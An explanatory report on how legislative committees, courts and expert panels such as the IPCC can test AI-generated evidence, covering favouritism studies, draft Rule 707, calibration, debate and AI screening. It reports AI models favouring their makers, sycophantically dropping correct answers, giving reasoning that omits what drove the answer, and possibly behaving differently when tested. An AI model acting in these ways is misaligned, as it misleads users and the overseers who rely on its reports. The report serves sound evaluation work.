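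On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, and each of these results is very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no such evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. This could be real progress or coincidence, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and adjusting their behaviour.

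A single answer would not reveal this bias, which is visible only in comparison with how the model treats other companies and how other models treat DeepSeek. One prompt asked whether a story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's model answered no, on the grounds that a competitor's unproven claim was a poor basis for regulation. Finke and Casper present this as an example of a particularly favourable answer, but a neutral lawyer might have given the same one.

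Betley and colleagues made a similar comparison using a forecast. In their prompt, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which made their maker look like a safer investment. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely stated that its estimate was biased. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. The studies also differ on OpenAI, perhaps because discussing a scandal is a different task from forecasting a crash.

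Neither study tested advice on a bill, but a committee can adapt the method. It could describe a safety incident to a model, ask whether the law should require the company to report it, and then repeat the question with only the company's name changed. If the model is stricter with its maker's competitors than with its maker, the committee has found a bias. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none, on politically sensitive subjects, and the same advice would suit a committee.

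Neither measure works when the companies want the same thing. If every developer wants to avoid a licensing scheme, models from five developers might all play down its benefits, and changing the company's name would make no difference. Nobody has shown that they would, but a committee that wants to rule it out needs advice from people with no ties to the industry.

### Human advisers frame and flatter too

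Officials told ministers what they wanted to hear long before chatbots existed. Civil servants leave out options that their department dislikes, consultants recommend work they would be paid to do, and AlgorithmWatch accepts that bias and hidden influence have always been risks in government. If committees manage with human advisers despite these problems, it may seem unfair to require swap tests for AI systems.

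One reply is that a single model can advise many offices. Finke and Casper point out that people's biases differ, whereas every copy of a model has the same biases. Suppose five departments review a traffic plan, and each adviser has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking parking charges as an option. If the advisers think independently, all five will miss it about once in 400 plans (0.3⁵). If all five instead consult one model with the same 30 per cent chance of overlooking it, and all get the same answer, the government will miss it in 30 plans out of 100. Real advisers are less independent than this, since many studied the same subjects at the same universities, but they still differ more than copies of one program.

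Lucau and Voicu add that politicians can judge human advisers by their records, affiliations and political commitments. A minister who knows that his adviser used to work for a bus company can allow for that, but he cannot inspect a model's training data.

In one respect, though, the model is easier to check than a human adviser, who would remember earlier conversations. In a single morning, a junior official can ask a chatbot the same question twenty times, posing as ten different people, with nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

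## Testing whether the system is a reliable source

When the Pennsylvania member asked in 2024 what share of American jobs would involve AI in five years, nobody could look up the answer. A committee that receives a forecast usually has to vote before anyone knows whether it was right. The committee can still judge the source by asking whether anyone has validated the system on similar questions and how its earlier forecasts turned out. Staff can also question the system further and compare its answer with those from other sources.

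### A proposed court rule for machine evidence

American federal courts have tried to write down what prior validation should involve. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system must meet these requirements for the system's output too.

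A party can avoid the four tests by presenting the system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

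The committee chaired by Furman, a federal judge, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert would have to pass Rule 702's four tests if the same statement from a human witness would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report, in a malpractice case, that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

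Most people who commented thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply the higher standard to location data and surveillance footage, which they now routinely admit. Others found the draft too narrow, because it would apply only when a party acknowledges using AI. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters also complained about cost, since a litigant with little money might be unable to hire an expert to examine a complex system.

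The US Department of Justice, whose representative had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, sent a 13-page letter. The department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules were already adequate, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the draft rule's goals but warned that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that a rule covering AI evidence offered without an expert would make such evidence easier to admit. Andrea Roth, who wrote *Machine Testimony*, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360 reports. She is right about current law, but lawyers might still read a rule that explains how to offer AI evidence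 without an expert as permission to try it.

The committee's redraft addresses this worry by normally requiring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft covers only artificial intelligence and requires a party to warn the other side in advance. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note advises courts to reject the evidence in most cases, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

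In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the redraft out for comment until it had heard from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). No federal court therefore uses Rule 707 as a procedure, though it is still a source of ideas.

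Bellin proposes instead that courts treat an AI system's statement as hearsay and exclude it unless an existing exception applies. Furman's committee thinks the current hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's plan might work well in court, but it would be of little use to a legislative committee, which routinely hears second-hand claims and has no exceptions to sort them by.

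In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reported in November that the proposal was with the province's attorney general. Like the Justice Department, the Toronto Lawyers' Association had objected that existing rules could already cover AI evidence.

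### What a committee could copy

The most useful idea in Rule 707 is that whoever offers the machine's conclusion must show that the machine is reliable. If a manufacturers' association submits a model's forecast that a state grant will create 1,000 jobs, a committee's staff could take the redraft's list of what a judge should consider, which is in its note, and turn each item into a question for the association.

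| What the draft note asks a judge to consider | What staff could ask the association |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the population in the case | Did the data include grants in rural counties like ours, or mostly in large cities? |
| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | For how many past grants has someone compared the forecast with the jobs that followed? |
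| What records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce the output | Can we run the forecast again and get the same figure? |
| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system and have access to it | Who has tested it, apart from its developer and you? |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works | Will you give us the assumptions and data that we would expect from an economist? |

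The number of tests matters as much as the success rate. If the forecast came close enough for 18 of 20 past grants, the system's true success rate could plausibly be between 70 and 97 per cent. With 180 successes out of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent.

Unlike a court, a committee also usually lacks an opposing party with a strong motive to find faults, but it could borrow the notice requirement to make up for this. If the association had to submit its forecast and the validation results two weeks before the hearing, staff could send them to a taxpayers' group that opposes the grant and ask what is wrong with them.

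The association may not be able to answer every question. Developers of commercial tools are often reluctant to disclose their methods, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out. A judge can exclude the evidence if the developer refuses. A committee could publish the forecast with a note that nobody has validated it, and decline to rely on the forecast in its own report.

An institution that buys its own system should check that the contract allows testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that almost licensed an AI platform under terms that banned any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed at the last minute, which suggests that the vendor hadn't considered it essential. The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to keep the right to test AI tools that they use in high-stakes settings.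 This requirement doesn't apply to Congress, so a congressional committee would have to insist on the same terms itself.

### When a benchmark score does not support the claim

Companies often offer benchmark scores as proof of reliability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief for policymakers, proposes three steps for judging such evidence.

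1. Decide whether the claim is about something that people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence.
2. State the claim exactly. "This model can serve as a calculator" is a much smaller claim than "this model is intelligent".
3. Ask whether the test results support that claim.

The last step uses five kinds of validity. Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity means that its scores agree with an established standard. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended ability rather than, for example, skill at taking tests. External validity means that the result holds in other settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of how people interpret and use the score.

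Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 per cent of the time. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised questions in other sciences, because GPQA has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. It largely fails to support the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, which would need evidence from other kinds of reasoning task.

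A company might cite its model's GPQA score to a budget committee when offering the model to estimate what bills will cost. GPQA tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from a list, whereas estimating a bill's cost requires finding the data and guessing how many people will claim the benefit. A better test would take 50 laws passed in recent years, give the model only what was known when each one passed, and compare its estimates with actual spending. The test should also compare the budget office's original estimates with actual spending, because a model that is often wrong may still be worth using if the office was wrong more often.

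Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of GPQA subjective, and their framework doesn't specify how much evidence a committee should require. It is still useful for spotting claims that are much broader than the tests behind them. Such claims can end up in law, since the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models.

Ho and colleagues point out that even a well-chosen benchmark can mislead. Its answers may have been in the training text, and once most models score close to 100 per cent, it can't distinguish between them. A fixed set of questions also leaves out what real users do, such as asking a vague question and then arguing with the answer.

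### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster's track record is worth examining next because even a novice can use it. In Goldman's example, a novice can judge an astronomer by whether a predicted eclipse happened. Judging probabilistic forecasts takes more than one event, because a forecast of 70 per cent is compatible with either outcome.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If a model assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 50 claims and only 30 of them are true, it is overconfident, and a committee should treat its 80 per cent as roughly 60 per cent.

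The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome,

(1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *f*ᵢ is a forecast probability, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives three bills probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 of passing, and only the first passes. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.18. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

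A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Lower scores are better, and if she believes that a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain that it will pass.

Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 30 of 100 bills pass. A forecaster who says 30 per cent for every bill is perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't told the committee which bills are more likely to pass. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A second forecaster says 80 per cent for 30 of the bills, of which 24 pass, and 9 per cent for the other 70, of which 6 pass. She is about as well calibrated, but her score is 0.10.

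Language models' stated confidence has tended to be too high. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and found that every model's stated confidence in its answers exceeded its accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, so newer models may have improved. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that training can also make calibration worse. Before the company trained the model to be a helpful assistant, the probabilities it assigned to answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was weaker afterwards.

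### Results in forecasting tournaments

Testing a model on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes. A web search can also reveal the answer, even when the tester limits it to pages from before the event, because some of those pages were updated later. The most convincing tests therefore use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases new forecasting questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from sources such as economic statistics. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The gap corresponds to a small difference in accuracy. A calibrated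 forecaster who is equally confident every time would score 0.081 by being right about 91 per cent of the time, and 0.101 by being right about 89 per cent.

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. The institute extrapolated that the best models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a contest open to human forecasters, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth. A committee therefore has no good reason to dismiss a forecast just because a machine made it. But Mantic's system combined language models with a lot of other software, so its record isn't evidence for an answer that a submitter got by typing one question into a chatbot.

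Good tournament results are also weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose a certain kind of flood has a 1 per cent chance each year. A forecaster who says 1 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 5 per cent a score of 0.0115. That difference would be lost among the results of other questions, yet a government might build a barrier at 5 per cent and not at 1. Even 100 separate tests might not help, because the chance of seeing no flood in any of them is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

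Forecasts that depend on a policy are even harder to score. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 new jobs if the state offers a grant and 200 if it doesn't. The state can only do one or the other, so nobody can observe both outcomes and check the difference between them, which is what the state wanted to know. Past grants in other states can help, but the states that offered them may have differed from the rest in other ways. A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a model predicts a teacher shortage and the government responds by recruiting more teachers, the shortage may never come, and a useful forecast will look like a mistake.

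A committee that gets similar forecasts every year could at least keep a log of the model's version, the exact question, the probability and the date when someone will know the answer. Staff could then use the same method to score human witnesses, few of whom have ever had their forecasts checked this way.

### Asking again and asking why

Where there is no track record, staff can still question the system. The simplest test is to ask the same question several times in new conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They collected several answers to each question, grouped those that had the same meaning, and calculated

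*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Ten answers that agree give *H* = 0. If five say that the grant created jobs and five say that it didn't, *H* is 1, and the model is probably guessing. Across a range of models and question sets, wrong answers tended to come with higher values than right ones. The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because ten identical wrong answers also give zero.

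Varying the question can expose some of those errors, even if nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives a bill a 30 per cent chance of passing by June and, in another conversation, a 25 per cent chance of passing by December, at least one figure must be wrong, since any bill that passes by June has also passed by December. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found contradictions of this kind in GPT-4's forecasts. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong.

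Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test because a model may change its answer only because the user questioned it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models often abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt, a form of sycophancy.

A committee can ask a chatbot to explain its answer, as it would ask a human expert, but the explanation may not describe how the chatbot produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method that schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

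Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that text is complete. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Similarly, if an official included a minister's view in a prompt, the model's reasoning could look sensible without mentioning that this view had decided the answer.

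A model's written reasoning is probably more revealing on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when models could solve a task only by writing out their steps, they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. In such cases, the written steps may be part of how the model reaches its answer rather than an explanation added to it. But users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary of this reasoning.

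Asking for reasons is still worthwhile, provided staff treat the reply as an argument to check and not as a record of how the model reached its answer. If the chatbot says that the grant will create 1,000 jobs because a similar grant in Ohio did, a clerk can check how many jobs the Ohio grant created. A swap test is a better way to find out what influenced the answer. None of these tests is conclusive, because AI systems may behave differently when their input looks like a test.

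### How many opinions five models are worth

Agreement between models proves less when they tend to make the same mistakes, which is called correlated error.

Suppose *n* models each estimate the number of jobs, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*, so the models are worth only as much as

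*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67 in this case. Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would do as well as a thousand such models. A committee would therefore usually gain more from one economist who uses different data than from a sixth chatbot.

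*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. More worryingly, so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

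That 60 per cent and the ρ in the formula measure different things, but one example can use both. Suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and each picked its wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 94 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, the figure falls to 83 per cent. Agreement still raises the chance that an answer is right above one model's 70 per cent, but by about half as much as it would if the errors were independent and the wrong answers random.

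Combining models can work well despite this. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of 12 models and that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions, though a study with so few questions could have missed a moderate difference. The models' forecasts were above 50 per cent on average, although slightly fewer than half of the events happened. Averaging can't remove this bias, but a committee can partly correct for it by asking half of the models whether the bill will pass and the other half whether it will fail.

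Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. If four models predict 1,000 jobs and a fifth predicts 100, the lower figure may exclude hiring that the firms had already planned. A clerk can check whether the firms had such plans.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

Another way to use a second model is to have it attack the first one's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) for cases where the AI systems know more than the person judging them. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument could still recognise it when the other model pointed it out.

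Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between two copies of a model helps a judge answer questions about short stories. Both copies read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the debate and any quotations that a program had confirmed were in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

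The verified quotations probably matter a lot, because they give the judge some facts that neither side can invent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates on a wider range of tasks. Debate always worked better than hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results in mathematics and logic were mixed.

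*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested people on a task closer to a committee's work, judging factual claims about Covid-19. Judges who read a debate between two AI systems were 10 percentage points more accurate overall than those who consulted one system. People with mainstream views about the pandemic gained 15 points, while sceptics, whose own beliefs made it harder to judge the claims accurately, gained about 5.

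A committee could try this with the forecast of 1,000 jobs. Staff would tell one copy of a model to defend the figure and another to attack it, limit both to the same length, and require a source for every claim so that a clerk could check the quotations. They should then run the debate again with the sides in the opposite order, in case members favour the side that goes last.

All three experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right. Nobody can do that for a forecast until the date arrives, or for a question of values, which has no answer to check against. Debate also doesn't correct errors that both sides share. If the model has no information about the study showing that firms took the grant for jobs they had already planned, neither copy will mention it, and the members will have to learn about it from another source.

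## How expert panels, assessment bodies and summits admit AI contributions

Legislators who cannot judge a claim themselves often rely on an assessment body, a standing or appointed panel that reviews evidence and reports to governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. Because so many governments rely on IPCC reports, a chatbot's error in a report could do more damage than the same error in a single submission.

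The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) describes the panel's procedures and includes its authors' own views on AI. Members of a steering committee wrote the briefing for two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

### An AI-written paragraph in an IPCC chapter

Suppose someone writing a chapter on cities asks a chatbot for a paragraph on street trees and pastes in the answer. The paragraph states with "high confidence" that trees lower summer air temperatures in tropical cities by 2–4°C, and it cites three papers. One of them does not exist, one supports the claim for a single city, and one gives temperatures for pavements, which shade cools much more than it cools the air.

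Governments and observer organisations nominate five or six people for every IPCC author position, and the elected scientists who lead each working group select from them. This keeps chatbots off the author list, but a two-page CV and a form don't show whether a nominee will use a chatbot to write. A specialist in urban climate would probably notice the mistake about pavements, but an author who works on city finance might not. People are probably most tempted to use a chatbot on the subjects they know least.

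The rules on literature give priority to peer-reviewed work, so the author could hardly cite the chatbot itself. A reference check should expose the invented paper. Much of that checking falls to assistants called chapter scientists, whose role the IPCC's formal procedures do not mention. The last full assessment had about 60,000 references. The pavement study would pass a check that only confirmed it exists, and so would a genuine article containing a mistake copied from a chatbot.

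Outside experts then comment on one draft, and experts and governments comment on the next. Authors must answer every comment, and two or three review editors per chapter check that they have considered each one. The IPCC publishes all the comments and answers. In the last assessment, the second round brought 32,000 comments on the volume about cutting emissions. That is 11 to 16 comments a page for a report of 2,000 to 3,000 pages, though reviewers surely concentrate on some pages and skip others. They are more likely to spot the pavement error than a missing study from Lagos, because an omission doesn't put a false statement in the draft.

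Expert review can leave an error in place even when a reviewer questions it. In 2007 an IPCC report said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". The claim came from a campaign group's report that had relied on a magazine article. During the review, Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, but it stayed in the report. After the press found this and other errors, the IPCC asked for an independent review and then changed its rules on preparing reports, expressing uncertainty and correcting mistakes, according to a paper by the IPCC secretariat (2026).

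The last safeguard is graded confidence language. Authors rate a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree. An author who did this for the tree paragraph would find only one study of one city, which is far too little for high confidence. But if the author keeps the chatbot's rating, readers can't tell that nobody assessed the evidence. Thousands of sentences in IPCC reports end with such a rating, so a model trained on them can easily add one. Governments approve only the summary for policymakers line by line, so they would probably never discuss a paragraph in a chapter.

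Review comments can also contain AI text. Expert reviewers nominate themselves, subject to screening, and a chatbot can produce a hundred comments in minutes. At ten minutes per reply, answering 32,000 comments takes about 5,300 hours. If chatbots doubled the number of comments, each of 220 authors would need about 24 more hours. Some of the extra comments would be useful, and wrong ones wouldn't harm the report if authors rejected them, but authors would have less time for the other comments.

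### Rules at the IPCC and the UN Environment Programme

The first report of the IPCC's current, seventh cycle is on climate change and cities. According to the workshop briefing, the scientists in charge of the report have given its authors a guidance note on AI, dated October 2025. Authors may not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data if they document the use and verify the results. A seven-page table sorts uses into permitted, permitted with caution and prohibited. Each chapter team must declare its AI use, and support staff check all submissions for AI text and plagiarism.

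These rules would prohibit the tree paragraph even if every word were true. They are hard to enforce because AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, so the IPCC relies mostly on honest declarations of AI use. Even a permitted AI translation can change a finding, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces".

The note covers only the cities report. In March 2026 the IPCC's Bureau, its elected scientific leadership, told governments that the organisation still needed operational guidance on AI. It reported strong consensus at the February workshop for a standing body to write and update the guidance. Bureau member Bart van den Hurk said participants had agreed more easily on UN principles for AI than on how to put them into practice.

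Governments disagreed about how strict the rules should be, according to submissions that the IPCC (2026) collected at its March session in Bangkok. Finland wanted formal requirements, while Britain recommended guidance and Germany wanted guidance that would not disrupt the assessment. Kenya was concerned about unequal access to AI, and India about discriminatory bias. Saudi Arabia asked for strict limits so that nobody treats AI as an authoritative source, and Russia called any reference to AI in reports unacceptable.

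The IPCC then left the review of its principles and procedures to future sessions. The physical science group had already scheduled expert review of its first draft for 10 August to 2 October, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC authors meet for Second Lead Author Meeting of Working Group I*. The next session, in Addis Ababa in October, ended without agreement on the budget or on when to publish the reports. UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 authors promised to continue their work anyway.

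The UN Environment Programme went further for the seventh edition of its Global Environment Outlook. It required contributing experts to draft all text, research and graphics themselves and barred them from putting AI-generated text directly into manuscripts. Any other use of generative AI needed the programme's prior approval and disclosure in the publication. Prior approval can stop a bad use before it affects a chapter, whereas the IPCC's declaration may reveal it only afterwards. But somebody has to judge every request, which could be slow with hundreds of authors. The programme also advised limiting recordings of its experts, because someone could use them to make avatars that impersonate the experts.

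### The international panels on AI

Two international panels assess AI itself. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its writers have full discretion over the content. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. At its first meeting, in March 2026, António Guterres told them that they would establish their own working methods within months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Both groups can therefore decide how their authors use AI without the line-by-line negotiation that an IPCC summary requires.

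Expert panels, assessment bodies and summits have a particular reason to be careful with AI contributions, because a model with a slight bias towards its maker could make a passage on that company's safety record too favourable without adding a false statement.

Expert consensus doesn't guarantee neutral framing. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who design and train these systems. Other experts may think the wording is harmless, but someone checking the report's facts would have no reason to question it.

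A panel can tell readers in one line what part AI played. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, states in its report on the Bangkok session, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2026), that "Generative AI was not used in the production of this report." Outsiders can't verify this, but if it proved false, the writers would have misled their readers on the record.

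### What AI screening misses in systematic reviews

AI may affect assessments most by influencing which studies their authors read. Climate research doubles in volume roughly every five to six years, so IPCC authors increasingly need systematic reviews. In these, researchers set a question and search rules in advance, screen every record they find, and combine the results of the studies that qualify. Software can do much of the tedious work of screening tens of thousands of titles and abstracts.

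Four organisations that set standards for evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) agreed on a common position on AI in 2025. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025) makes reviewers ultimately responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. According to Cochrane, reviewers must also report their use of AI transparently and ensure that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. One of the statement's main reasons for common standards is that commercial interests often drive new AI tools, whose limits are often opaque and which lack appropriate validation.

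The four organisations support the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis for reviewers, software developers and the organisations they work with. More than 30 authors have worked on it. They first published it in September 2024, expanded it to three papers in 2025 and have submitted these to a journal, according to slides from the National Academies. One question in the slides is what counts as "acceptable validation" of an AI tool.

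The most important measure of a screening tool is sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it keeps. In 2021 James Thomas and colleagues tested a program that Cochrane uses to recognise reports of randomised trials. Of 44,007 trials that Cochrane reviews had included, it kept 43,783, a sensitivity of 99.5 per cent. It missed 224, and was more likely to miss older trials. The result is impressive, but the program only had to recognise a type of study, not decide whether the study answered a particular question.

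General language models have had more trouble with that harder decision. In 2024 Guo and colleagues had an OpenAI model apply the criteria of six medical reviews to more than 24,000 titles and abstracts, and it kept only 76 per cent of the relevant papers. A year later, Cao and colleagues reported that a system they had built kept 96.7 per cent, against 81.7 per cent for human screeners working in pairs. If independent tests confirm this, reviewers who refuse to use AI could miss more relevant studies than those who use it.

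At a sensitivity of 95 per cent, the tool misses 5 of every 100 relevant studies. Suppose a search finds 50,000 records, 2,000 of them relevant, and the tool correctly rejects 90 per cent of the irrelevant ones. It passes on 1,900 relevant and 4,800 irrelevant records. People then read 6,700 records instead of 50,000, but they never see 100 relevant studies. In a small review the loss can matter more, because a missed study might be the only one from Africa. If only 20 relevant studies exist, the tool has a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

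The tools may also miss some kinds of study more often than others. The IPCC briefing warns that some of them work less well on text in languages other than English. If 1,600 of the 2,000 relevant studies are in English and a tool keeps 99 per cent of those but only 79 per cent of the other 400, it loses 16 studies in English and 84 in other languages, even though its overall sensitivity is 95 per cent.

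Reading a sample of the rejected records is a weak check. Only 100 of the 43,300 rejected records in this example are relevant, so a random sample of 500 has about a 31 per cent chance of containing none of them. A better check is to collect studies that experts already know are relevant, including some in each major language, and count how many the tool keeps.

### Robots at a summit in Geneva

At a UN climate conference, delegations negotiate a draft decision and put square brackets around the wording they dispute, so a false premise that suits everyone may never be bracketed. Governments also negotiate the summary of an IPCC assessment, but there the authors can check each sentence against the underlying report.

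Nine humanoid robots took questions from reporters at the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in Geneva in July 2023. Most had their makers beside them. Sophia, a robot from Hanson Robotics, said robots could lead more efficiently than humans because they lack the biases and emotions that cloud decisions. Its maker, David Hanson, disagreed, and according to Reuters the robot then changed its answer, saying humans and AI could "create an effective synergy".

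The robots also gave different answers on regulation. Ai-Da, which had appeared before the House of Lords the year before, supported the view that some kinds of AI need rules. Desdemona's answer was that it believed in opportunities, not limitations. A delegate could have quoted a robot in support of either position. The Associated Press noted that the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers.

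Sophia's change of mind could have been a sensible correction, sycophancy or part of a script. If a language model produced the answers, testers could learn more by repeating the exchange many times, with Hanson objecting to whichever answer the robot gave. If the robot abandoned "humans lead better" as readily as "robots lead better", its final answer would only reflect Hanson's objection.

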